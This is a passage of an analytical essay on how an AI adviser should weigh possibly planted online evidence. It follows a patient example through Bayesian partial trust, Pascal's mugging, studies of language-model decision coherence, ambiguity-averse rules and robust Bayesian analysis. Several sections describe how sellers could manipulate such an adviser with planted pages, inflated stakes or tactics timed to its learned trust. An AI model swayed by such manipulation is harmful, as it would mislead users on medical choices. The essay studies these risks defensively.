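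Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police identity parades. In the eyewitness experiments they drew on, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that in one parade in a hundred, something makes the suspect so conspicuous that each witness has a 90% chance of picking him, whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, confidence in his guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one parade in ten thousand goes wrong, confidence peaks after five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Both failure rates are assumptions, though Gunn and colleagues suspect that real parades go wrong more often than that.

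Gunn and colleagues find a similar intuition in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, judged most capital cases with 23 members, and it acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud's reason for this is the need to leave time for finding points in the defendant's favour, so the statistical reading is modern. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule for acting on strong evidence needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

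A critical page can therefore be reassuring. With m at 10%, four favourable pages and one critical page give a posterior of 94%, compared with 50% for five favourable pages, because the seller in this model never publishes criticism. A real seller could easily add a lukewarm review, so an adviser shouldn't apply the result mechanically. The fall in confidence also depends on the assumption that planted pages carry no information. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the faulty source still carries a little information, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as observations accumulate.

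### Updating under partial trust

An adviser who discounts evidence in this way can still follow Bayes' rule, as Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They consider a person who learns how a source is supposed to produce its signals but does not fully believe this official account. The person applies Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where σ is the official account, τ is the person's trust in it, and ρ is the person's own theory of what happens otherwise.

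In the patient's case, σ is the honest reviewer who is right 80% of the time, ρ is the seller who praises the treatment whatever the truth, and τ is 1 − m. One of Noor and Yang's examples is a sender who poses as truthful but reports the same signal in every case.

Someone who only partly trusts a message is sensitive to how rare such messages are, while a fully trusting Bayesian cares only about the likelihood ratio. For example, a text message asking for money is alarming from a relative and suspicious from an acquaintance, even if both are ten times more likely to send it when in real need. Suppose the relative would ask with probability 10% if in need and 1% if not, the acquaintance would ask with probability 1% if in need and 0.1% if not, and there is a 1% chance in either case that a scammer is writing. The likelihood ratio for real need is then 5.5 for the relative and 1.8 for the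 acquaintance. The same reasoning applies to a medical site that hardly ever praises anything and suddenly raves about one product.

Noor and Yang list the properties that characterize Bayesian updating, and prove that a person who gives up only one of them, insensitivity to rarity, must reason as if from a mixture of this kind. Doubting a source is a reason to enlarge the model, and Bayes' rule still applies. The mixture can also include several suspicions, such as that a seller wrote the pages, that a fan did, or that they garble a real trial. Averaging these theories, each weighted by its probability, gives a single ρ.

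The posterior is then the average of the adviser's posteriors under each theory, weighted by each theory's probability after the evidence. At m = 10%, that is 49.5% × 94.1% for honest pages plus 50.5% × 20% for planted ones, which gives the 57% in the table.

Such suspicion makes the adviser too pessimistic on average when the pages are in fact honest. Averaged over everything three honest pages might say, a trusting adviser's posterior is 20%, the same as its prior. An adviser with m at 10% ends up at 16% on average, because it discounts unanimous praise and takes criticism at full strength. Noor and Yang find a form of confirmation bias when the adviser instead suspects the source of producing random noise. Advisers with strong views on either side discount evidence that contradicts them and, on average, become more convinced.

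### True evidence and the meaning of silence

The earlier example, in which a seller picks out three favourable verdicts from ten honest reviews, gave a posterior of 44% on the assumption that the seller would show exactly three verdicts however many good ones came in. A seller with eight good verdicts would more likely show all eight, so the absence of more good verdicts is also evidence.

Economists have studied withheld evidence since the early 1980s. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect that any product information a seller withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis the same year. The argument assumes that a seller can withhold a test result but cannot falsify it. If buyers took silent sellers to be average, every seller with an above-average result would publish it. The sellers still silent would then be worse than average, so buyers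 would lower their estimate. The best of those sellers would then gain by publishing, and this would continue until only sellers with the worst result had nothing to gain by publishing.

Now suppose the adviser knows that there were ten reviewers and that the seller would show every favourable verdict. Three favourable pages then imply that the other seven verdicts were unfavourable, so the likelihood ratio is 1/256 and the posterior is 0.1%. The same three pages, all true, can support a posterior of 94%, 44% or 0.1%, depending on what the adviser believes about how the pages reached it.

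This sceptical reading works only if the adviser knows what the seller could have shown. If the seller is equally likely to have commissioned three reviews or ten, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4 and the posterior is 38%. Full scepticism would also be unfair to a small maker who could afford only three reviews, or who would have to pay to publish more.

A lack of strong evidence can count against a claim even when nobody is hiding anything. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) gives conditions under which another piece of weak evidence for a hypothesis makes it less probable. Many small supporting studies suggest that people are interested in the question, in which case someone should have produced strong evidence by now if the hypothesis is true. Psychologists had observed that weak supporting evidence sometimes lowers people's confidence, and had treated this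 as a mistake. But lower confidence may well be the right response to forty testimonials for a heavily promoted treatment that has had no clinical trial.

### Why give m a number?

The standard defence of putting a probability on something that nobody can look up goes back to a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage began with preferences between acts, whose consequences depend on the state of the world. He required these preferences to be complete, so that the person can compare any two acts, and transitive, so that they never run in a circle. Under his best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same consequences make no difference to the choice between them. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these and a few more technical axioms chooses as if they had a single probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and maximized expected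 utility.

A related argument, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets. Suppose an adviser says there is a 60% chance that the treatment works and a 60% chance that it does not. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the treatment works, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 for a certain return of $1. Degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability never commit anyone to a set of bets that is sure to lose.

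These arguments apply to m as to any other unknown, so the adviser can assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose it initially thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely. Because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in m, only the average of m matters for this decision. That average is 5.5%, which gives a posterior of 68%, and the adviser recommends the specialist. Averaging the two posteriors, 88% and 57%, would wrongly give 72%, because three unanimous pages are more likely in a market with a lot of planting. After seeing them, the adviser should think 10% more probable than 1%, by 63% to 37%.

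An adviser certain of 1% would have told the patient to switch, and one certain of 10% would have told the patient to stay. Being unsure which is right leads to a third recommendation, to go and find out, and it does so without any extra rule for caution. (Maxmin and minimax regret would keep the two figures apart instead of averaging them.)

This is a strength of the expected-utility rule, but Savage's theorem is only about whether an adviser's choices are consistent with each other. An adviser who is certain that nobody ever plants evidence can still satisfy every axiom.

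### An opponent who influences m

The patient's advice depends on whether m is nearer 1% or 10%, and there is little evidence to estimate it from. The experiments on planted pages did not measure how common such pages are. An assistant could count known cases of manipulation, but the count would miss the successful ones.

How often sellers plant pages may also depend on whether their treatment works. Makers of useless treatments need planted pages more, since honest reviewers will not praise them. Suppose that sellers plant pages for 1% of treatments that work and 10% of those that do not. Given the prior of 20%, the overall manipulation rate is 8.2%. If the adviser puts that single figure into the formula, it gets a posterior of 61% and recommends the specialist, but if it uses the two separate rates, it gets 55% and tells the patient to stay. Makers of good treatments may instead plant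 more pages because they have more money for promotion, and then planted pages would be a mildly good sign.

Sellers can also adapt to the adviser. If an assistant estimates m from last year's pages, sellers can wait until it has learned to trust them, then plant pages when a valuable product comes out. Noor and Yang note that their model requires trust and the alternative theory to stay fixed when the source's official account changes. A strategic sender may change tactics when the account changes, and the account itself may be a clue to whether the sender is honest.

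The problem is starker in cryptography. Programs often have to check whether a number is prime, using a test that wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time in each round. If a number was drawn at random and passes, one can calculate the probability that it is prime. But Gunn and colleagues argue that this calculation is useless if an opponent supplied the number, because one must assume he chose a composite. They instead calculate how often a composite number would pass. Each extra round reduces that probability, but never below the chance that a memory fault has disabled the test, which they estimate at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program left running for a month.

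In the patient's case, the adviser could similarly ask how often a determined seller would get a useless treatment recommended, rather than how probable it is that the treatment works. If the adviser says "switch" whenever it finds three favourable pages, the seller succeeds every time it gets three such pages into the results. The expected-utility rule accounts for this only as far as m does.

### Invented stakes

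Expected utility multiplies probabilities by stakes, and a seller can try to influence both. Suppose one of the pages claims that the patient's current treatment slowly destroys the liver, a harm the patient would rate at −10,000. The adviser doubts the claim and gives it a probability of 1%. Staying now has an expected utility of −100. Switching at once has an expected utility of −30, even if the probability that the new treatment works is still at its prior of 20%. Leaving the specialist aside, any probability above 0.3% for the liver claim reverses the advice. If the seller multiplies the claimed harm by ten, the threshold falls to 0.03%.

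Philosophers call the extreme form of this Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue of that name, an unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times the amount. When the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the amount, Pascal reasonably replies that he finds this promise much less believable.

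The mugger then claims magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger now offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is almost 100 days. Pascal maximizes expected utility and puts no upper limit on utility, so he hands over the wallet.

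One common diagnosis is that Pascal's mistake is stating a probability before he hears the offer. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) compares his position to a game in which each player names a number and the higher one wins, which few people would play if they had to go first. Pascal should have stuck to his earlier reply that bigger promises deserve less belief. If his credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. In the patient's case, the adviser's credence in a claimed harm of −100,000 would have to be at most a tenth of its credence in a claimed harm of −10,000.

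An adviser has good reasons to lower its credence in this way when a seller may be behind the claim. The seller can write a bigger number with no extra effort, but a bigger harm would be harder to miss. If a widely used treatment were destroying livers, we would expect regulators to have issued warnings and hospitals to have reported cases, so the absence of both is strong evidence against the claim. Someone could also just as easily invent a catastrophe that would follow from switching, and an adviser with no better reason to believe one story than the other can treat the two as cancelling out.

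But a fixed penalty for large stakes can go wrong. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" on such hypotheses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the original problem, objected that it could penalize claims probable enough to deserve attention. Some drugs do damage the liver, so a penalty could lead the adviser to discount a true warning. Another common remedy is to round very small probabilities down to zero. This would not help the patient much either, because the invented harm needs a probability of only 0.3%, which is too large to ignore in medicine.

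In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. If an assistant's recommendation rests on one enormous, poorly supported number, a similar and sensible precaution would be to treat the recommendation as a probable error and check the number before using it.

### Do language models choose this way?

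All this assumes that an assistant can combine probabilities and stakes correctly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a measure, α, of how closely a model's choices follow expected utility when there is no answer key. It is 0 for a model that chooses at random and grows without limit as the model gets closer to always picking the best option. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, choosing which insurance claims to investigate and choosing between gambles on urns, some with unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperature settings, which control how random its output is.

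GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely as its temperature rose. On the urns, α fell from about 110 at the lowest setting to 52 at the highest. At those values, if two gambles differ in expected utility by 2% of the full range, GPT-4o chooses the better one about 90% of the time at the lowest setting and 74% at the highest. Claude's results were inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could not reliably have detected an effect as large as the one in GPT-4o.

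Helzner warns against reading α as a general score for rationality or using it to rank the two models, both of which are now old. The measure also cannot distinguish aversion to unknown odds from expected-utility maximization with pessimistic beliefs.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each case in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions gave the model a probability above which to act. Others implied the same threshold through how bad each kind of error would be or through the terms of a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the threshold on all three kinds of question, while weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question was about a bet. The study's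 thresholds ranged from 5% to 33%, so it did not test any as high as the patient's 60% and 85%.

Small models still have trouble making decisions that match their own probability estimates. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters. When asked for a probability and a decision without any reasoning, the models contradicted their stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the six. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), found that language models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

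A second problem in the small models matters more for planted evidence. Their probabilities changed when Yamin and colleagues added payoffs to the question without changing the evidence. A seller who exaggerates the stakes could therefore shift such a model's probabilities as well as its utilities. The models also seldom noticed when the question left out how bad an outcome would be, which they needed to know. Without reasoning, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on such questions, five of the six models got at least 93% right. A patient who asks whether to switch treatments will rarely mention how bad it would be to lose one that works, so an assistant needs to notice the omission and ask about it.

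These studies test whether a model acts sensibly on the probability it has, not whether someone has distorted that probability by planting evidence. Even in the werewolf games, where one player hides his role from the others, Smolin and Wilder examined how consistent a model's answers were with one another. A model could act perfectly on its probability and still give the patient bad advice. If it mistakes three planted pages for independent reviews, it will correctly conclude from a posterior of 94% that the patient should switch.

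## What do ambiguity-averse rules recommend instead?

An expected-utility adviser that gives m equal odds of being 1% or 10% uses the average, 5.5%, and sends the patient to the specialist. It would give the same advice if years of audits had shown that sellers plant 5.5% of such evidence. An ambiguity-averse adviser distinguishes the two cases because it treats a measured rate as a better basis for a risky choice than a guess that could be far too high or too low.

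### Bets that fit no single probability

The case for treating known and unknown probabilities differently goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. He devised an urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. But when one ticket wins on red or yellow and the other on blue or yellow, many of the same people choose blue or yellow, because they know that sixty of the ninety marbles would win.

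No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers the ticket on red to the ticket on blue must think that P(red) is greater than P(blue). Someone who prefers the ticket on blue or yellow to the ticket on red or yellow must think that P(blue) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(blue) greater than P(red), which contradicts the first choice. Differences in utility cannot explain the choices, since every ticket pays either the same prize or nothing. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both tickets pay the same if the marble is yellow, so what they pay on yellow should not affect the choice.

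In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described this behavior as deliberate and orderly, and argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases. But people are not always averse to ambiguity. Hill (2018) notes in the survey *Decision under Uncertainty* that when an urn may contain ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the urn with the unknown mixture. Ellsberg's bets show that there are orderly ways of choosing without a single probability, but they do not show whether a patient would be better off with an adviser who chose that way.

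### How each rule scores an option

In the formulas below, C is the set of probabilities that the adviser cannot rule out, and EU_p(f) is the expected utility of option f under one member p of that set. An adviser using the maxmin rule picks the option with the highest value of

min over p in C of EU_p(f).

This reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. If the prize is worth 1, the ticket on red is worth 1/3 and the ticket on blue has a worst case of 0. The ticket on blue or yellow is worth 2/3, while the ticket on red or yellow has a worst case of 1/3.

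Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maxmin rule its standard foundation in 1989. They kept Savage's requirement that an adviser can rank all options without cycles, but weakened his sure-thing principle. In their version, an adviser who prefers f to g must still prefer f after mixing both with the same sure outcome in the same proportion. They also assumed that a hedge between two equally good options is never worse than either one. A ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow each have a worst case of 0, but half a ticket on each pays half the prize whenever the marble is not red. This hedge is worth 1/3 whatever the mixture in the urn, so a maxmin adviser prefers it to either ticket.

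The rule can be very severe. As Hill explains, someone who knows nothing about an urn of black and white balls, and therefore keeps every probability from 0 to 1, would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy score in 1951, which mixes the worst case with the best:

α × (lowest EU_p(f)) + (1 − α) × (highest EU_p(f)).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism, and α = 1 gives the maxmin rule. The adviser has to pick α. Only the two extremes of the set affect the score.

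Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in the same year, scores f by its largest shortfall from whichever option is best under p:

max over p in C of [(highest EU_p of any option) − EU_p(f)].

The adviser picks the option with the lowest score. This assumes that missing a gain is as bad as suffering a loss of the same size.

The smooth ambiguity rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, needs more input. The adviser gives each p a weight μ(p), the probability that p is the right one, and picks the option with the highest value of

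sum over p of μ(p) × φ(EU_p(f)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ rises steeply at first and then flattens, low expected utilities count for more than high ones, and the more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin. The rule is attractive because it separates what the adviser believes, described by μ, from how much it dislikes ambiguity, described by φ. But an adviser with a precise weight for every value of m can average over m to get a single probability, and Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, asks why it doesn't simply use that. Marinacci answers that people can reasonably feel differently about randomness in the world and about not knowing which model of the world is right.

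Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences for economic policy makers who have one model and fear that it is slightly wrong. The score of f is

min over p of [EU_p(f) + θ × R(p, q)],

where q is the probability that the model gives and R(p, q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p departs from q. It is as if an opponent could replace q with any p that hurts the adviser, but had to pay for the size of the change. A small θ makes changes cheap, so the adviser is more cautious. This rule needs a trusted starting point q, but no fixed boundary around it.

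E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, keeps every option that is best under at least one p in C and discards the rest. It does not rank the options it keeps.

### Three answers for one patient

Suppose the adviser knows only that m is between 1% and 10%. After three favourable pages, the probability that the treatment works is then between 57% and 88%.

| Option | Expected utility at m = 1% | Expected utility at m = 10% | Largest regret | Best when m is |
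|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | above 8.5% |
| See the specialist | +2.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 | between 1.5% and 8.5% |
| Switch now | +3.9 | −11.7 | 11.7 | below 1.5% |

A maxmin adviser compares each option's worst case, which is always at m = 10%, and tells the patient to stay. An adviser using minimax regret recommends the specialist, because the visit's largest shortfall from the best option is smaller than any other option's. The visit falls 1.1 short of switching at m = 1% and 0.3 short of staying at m = 10%. E-admissibility excludes none of the options, because each is best for some m in the range.

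These regrets compare the adviser with someone who knows m. If we instead compare the adviser with someone who knows whether the treatment works, the largest expected regrets are 8.8 for staying, 6 for the specialist and 17.3 for switching, so the recommendation is still the specialist.

An adviser using the Hurwicz mixture tells the patient to switch if α is below about 9%, to stay if α is above about 89%, and to see the specialist otherwise. So the maxmin recommendation depends on a degree of pessimism that few people would choose if asked for a figure.

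The smooth rule leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose 1% and 10% are the only possibilities, with weights of 37% and 63% after the three pages. With a straight φ, the specialist scores +0.8. If φ instead leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by k, the score becomes 0.37 × 2.8 − k × 0.63 × 0.33, which is positive until k reaches about 5. The adviser would have to weigh an expected loss about five times as heavily as an expected gain before it told the patient to stay.

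For multiplier preferences, let q be 68%, the posterior at m = 5.5%. The specialist then scores better than staying as long as θ is above about 14. At that value, the imaginary opponent lowers the probability that the treatment works from 68% to 51% when the adviser evaluates the specialist, but to 6% when it evaluates switching, because the opponent can do much more damage there. No manipulation rate could justify 6%, which is well below the prior of 20%. Multiplier preferences therefore guard against errors of every kind, including a mistaken prior, so they are poorly targeted at planted evidence.

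### Why the rules disagree

A maxmin adviser recommends staying because seeing the specialist is a third of a point worse at m = 10%, and ignores the 2.8 points that the visit would gain at m = 1%. Minimax regret includes those points because a patient who stays would miss them. If the adviser could lower the top of the range of m from 10% to 8%, the visit would be slightly better than staying even in the worst case, and a maxmin adviser would recommend it. An adviser using minimax regret would still recommend the visit even if the top of the range rose to almost 90%.

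This sensitivity matters because the adviser knows least about the top of the range. Under ambiguity-averse rules, the adviser doesn't have to choose a single value of m, but maxmin requires it to choose a highest value instead, and the recommendation can change just as abruptly with that value.

In this example a maxmin adviser is also hard to tell apart from a pessimistic expected-utility adviser. None of the options does worse when the treatment is more likely to work, so m = 10% is the worst case for all of them, and an expected-utility adviser certain of m = 10% would give the same advice. The two advisers can be told apart on Ellsberg's urn, where a ticket on blue or yellow does worst when there are no marbles of that color, so the two tickets have different worst cases.

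When options have different worst cases, a maxmin adviser can choose one that is not best under any probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six options and a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. The maxmin choice is a sure payment of 2.35, but at every probability in that range, at least one other option has an expected value of 2.40 or more. E-admissibility therefore excludes the sure payment. Maximality, a weaker test, discards an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability, so it keeps the sure payment.

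Something similar happens to the patient if we add a rival treatment that suits the people for whom the new one fails. The rival is worth +14 if the new treatment doesn't work and −4 if it does. The rival is best when m is above 4.6%, the specialist is best between 1.5% and 4.6%, and switching is best below 1.5%. Staying is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. A maxmin adviser still recommends staying, since the rival's worst expected utility is −1.8.

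Minimax regret does no better here. With the rival available, the largest regret is 3.9 for staying, 4.1 for the specialist and 5.7 for the rival. The adviser therefore tells the patient to stay, although it would have recommended the specialist without the rival. Adding an option that the adviser doesn't recommend has changed its choice between the other two. This is a standard objection to minimax regret, and it matters in practice for an assistant because the list of options often comes from the same search results as the evidence.

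Levi proposed discarding the inadmissible options first, then choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as security. With the rival on the list, an adviser following him would recommend the specialist, which has the best worst case of the three options left. With the original three options, it would tell the patient to stay, as any maxmin adviser would. An assistant could also stop after the first step and tell the patient that all three choices are defensible, depending on how common planted pages are. That would be honest, but the patient asked for advice because they didn't know how to choose.

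### More at stake, more confidence required

So far the range from 1% to 10% has been arbitrary. It might reflect what the adviser believes about sellers, or it might be wide because the adviser is timid. The maxmin rule does not distinguish between these explanations. Hill cites a theorem that if two maxmin advisers have the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set of probabilities contains the other's. A developer who saw only the advice could not tell whether an assistant was poorly informed or timid.

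*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes a model that separates belief from caution. In its opening example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 as representative and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is as likely to reach the surrounding farms as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. An expected-utility adviser would approve this project too, since multiplying the benefits and harms by a thousand does not change which option is best. The governor hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the estimate to rely on it when he has so much more to lose.

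Hill's principle is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it plays a role in the decision. To put this into practice, the adviser arranges its probabilities in nested sets, each inside the next. The smallest set holds its best estimates. If a claim is true throughout a much larger set, the adviser is more confident of it. A function D then assigns a set to each option, and the more is at stake, the larger the set. In the main version of the model, the adviser picks the option with the highest value of

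min over p in D(f) of EU_p(f),

and the stakes of an option are simply its worst possible outcome.

Hill also gives a numerical version of the governor's problem. An urn holds a million balls, of which at least 990,000 are certainly blue, and experts estimate that at most ten are red. A bet pays $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. Its worst expected value is $9,989.90 if the governor relies on the experts, but −$100 if he relies only on what is certain. A maxmin adviser with one fixed set of probabilities must either accept both this bet and one a thousand times larger, or reject both. In Hill's model, the governor can rely on the experts to accept the small bet and still refuse the large one.

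To test the model on the patient, we need some nested ranges for m. These are made up for illustration.

| Worst outcome of the option | Range of m to consider |
|---|---|
| −10 or better | 4% to 7% |
| Between −10 and −100 | 1% to 10% |
| Worse than −100 | 0% to 30% |

The worst outcome of seeing the specialist is −6, so the adviser uses only the range from 4% to 7% and scores the visit at +0.4. The worst outcome of switching is −40, so it uses the wider range from 1% to 10% and scores switching at −11.7. It therefore recommends the specialist. The maxmin adviser told the patient to stay because it applied as much caution to a low-stakes appointment as to giving up a treatment that works. Hill's model corrects this, which seems right.

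Suppose every outcome is ten times as large, as if the illness were life-threatening and the only available test were a risky biopsy. The biopsy's worst outcome is now −60, so the adviser uses the middle range and scores the biopsy at −3.3. Switching scores −225. The adviser therefore recommends staying, whereas an expected-utility adviser with m at 5.5% would still recommend the biopsy. Expected utility cannot produce this extra caution, which comes from the scale of the stakes alone.

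But most high-stakes queries are different. Suppose the benefit and harm of the treatment grow tenfold while the appointment still costs 6. Seeing the specialist then scores about +58 in Hill's model, and an expected-utility adviser recommends the visit just as firmly. Comparing the cost of a check with the size of the risk already justifies the usual advice to check before taking a big risk. Hill's model adds to this comparison when the check becomes more dangerous or expensive as the stakes rise, or when no check is available.

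The result also depends on what counts as the stakes. Hill mentions other definitions, one of which uses the worst outcome of any option on the list. For the original patient that outcome is −40, so the adviser would use the range from 1% to 10% for all three options and tell the patient to stay. Hill leaves open which definition to use.

Invented stakes are a more serious problem for an assistant. If a page claims that the current treatment destroys the liver, staying on it appears to have a terrible worst outcome. An adviser following Hill's principle would then evaluate staying with its largest set of probabilities, which also allows the highest probability that the claim is true. The adviser would therefore take a claim more seriously the more harm it alleges. To prevent this, the principle needs a separate test of whether the stakes are real before they can widen the set.

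Hill defends the model partly for its division of labour. Experts can supply the nested sets, which describe how confident they are in various estimates, and policy makers can choose D, which expresses how much confidence they want before acting. In his example, two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. All the tests agree for one patient, but the evidence for the other is contradictory and two-thirds is only the doctor's best guess. It seems reasonable to be more careful with the second patient, and the model allows this without assigning the patients different probabilities.

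Hill also shows that an adviser who bets in this way never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose, even though it may refuse both to buy and to sell a bet at the same price, and may accept odds on a small bet that it would refuse on a large one. Critics of non-Bayesian rules also object to how they handle decisions made in sequence, but Hill thinks the advantages under severe uncertainty outweigh these objections.

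So an assistant has a principled reason to be more cautious when more is at stake, beyond what the utilities already imply. But the model doesn't determine how much more cautious it should be, such as whether an assistant facing a possible loss of 40 should consider manipulation rates up to 10% or up to 30%. For this patient, that upper limit matters more than the principle.

### Can a worst-case adviser learn anything?

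If the set of probabilities is wide enough, a maxmin adviser learns nothing from favourable pages. For example, if it cannot rule out that m is 100%, its worst case is that a seller planted every favourable page it finds, however many there are. It therefore tells the patient to stay, as it would have done without searching.

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) rejects the maxmin rule for this reason. In its game, an opponent called Nature chooses how informative the data will be. Against a maxmin adviser, Nature would choose pure noise, and the adviser's best reply would be to ignore the data. Earlier economists avoided this by assuming that signals always carry at least some fixed amount of information. The 10% cap on m had a similar effect in the patient's case, allowing three favourable pages to raise the worst-case posterior from 20% to 57%.

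Che and colleagues use minimax regret instead. They measure the adviser's regret against an oracle who knows how good the data are but not the truth. An adviser who ignores the data has no regret if they are pure noise, because the oracle would ignore them too, but a lot of regret if they are good. Useless data are therefore no longer automatically the worst case.

In the patient's case, suppose m can be anything from 0 to 100%, so that after three favourable pages the posterior is between 20% and 94%. The largest regret is 7.1 for staying, 4 for seeing the specialist and 30 for switching, so the adviser recommends the specialist. After one or two favourable pages it would have recommended staying, so the pages do affect its advice. But no number of favourable pages would make it recommend switching, because the largest regret for switching stays at 30, while the largest regret for seeing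 the specialist never exceeds 6.

The model in *Learning Against Nature* is more general. The adviser starts with a 50% probability that a claim is true, sees n independent reports from a source of unknown accuracy, and then reports its new probability. Its regret is the squared difference between that probability and the oracle's. Che and colleagues choose this kind of measure because it represents a range of future decisions with different thresholds. A rule for a single decision tends to produce extreme beliefs, while a rule based on this measure produces moderate ones that the adviser can reuse.

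After one favourable report, the adviser should answer 75%. An oracle who knew the source was perfect would answer 100%, and one who knew it was worthless would answer 50%, so 75% is equally far from both. Nature's best strategy is to choose a perfect source or a worthless one with equal probability.

When there are many reports, Nature chooses pure noise a little over half the time and otherwise a source only slightly better than noise. Its accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.8/√n, which is 58% for a hundred reports and 50.8% for ten thousand. The adviser would recognize a perfect source because its reports would all agree. The adviser could also work out the truth from any source noticeably better than the one Nature chooses, while even the oracle could learn nothing from a noticeably worse one, so there would be nothing to regret. Because Nature can weaken the source as fast as the reports accumulate,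 the adviser's regret never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and the adviser does better with an ordinary source. If the source's accuracy is fixed above 50%, the adviser eventually learns the truth, but slowly. After n reports, the adviser's error shrinks in proportion to e^(−C√n), where C is larger for more accurate sources, while the oracle's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cn) for some constant c. To reduce the error from 1% to 0.01%, the oracle would need roughly twice as many reports and the robust adviser roughly four times as many.

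A robust adviser can still be overconfident in this model. After a single report from a source that is right 60% of the time, the adviser's answer of 75% is too confident. As the number of reports grows, the adviser almost always draws a weaker conclusion than the evidence justifies. Che and colleagues describe this underconfidence as the downside of guarding against a source that might be nearly worthless.

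It also matters when the adviser considers the worst case. In their model, the adviser commits to a way of reading the data before any arrive, and Nature fixes the quality of the source once. If the adviser instead looked for a new worst case after seeing each set of reports, its largest regret would not fall as reports accumulated. The calculation for the patient did this, taking the three pages as given and then considering every possible m. An assistant would do better to settle on a policy for reading reviews than to work out a new one for each query, provided the quality of its sources is reasonably stable.

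That condition may not hold when a seller is involved, and a seller can also violate two of the model's other assumptions. The model treats the reports as independent, but a seller can write all of them. It also assumes that a source is never less accurate than a coin toss, so Nature can weaken the evidence but cannot reverse what it indicates. If sellers of useless treatments plant far more praise than sellers of good ones, favourable pages can become more common for treatments that fail than for those that work. An adviser that has ruled this out will grow more confident in the wrong answer as it reads more pages.

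## What does robust Bayesian analysis add?

The ambiguity-averse rules all started from the same range of posteriors for the patient, 57% to 88%, but used it differently. That range came from varying only the manipulation rate. Other parts of the calculation could also be wrong, including the 20% prior and the assumption that an honest reviewer is right 80% of the time.

Robust Bayesian analysis varies these inputs too. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes an analyst who pairs every prior in one class with every data model in another and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior for each pair. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest resulting values. If these are close together, the doubts about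 the inputs don't matter for this question, but if they are far apart, the single figure from an ordinary analysis would have been misleadingly exact.

Several statisticians arrived at this idea separately. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits I. J. Good with first arguing that vague prior knowledge supports only a class of priors rather than a single prior. In 1973, Peter Huber worked out the range of posteriors for an especially convenient class, which is still the usual starting point.

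### Doubting the prior

Huber's class is the contamination model. The analyst trusts a stated prior π₀ with probability 1 − ε and allows anything at all with probability ε:

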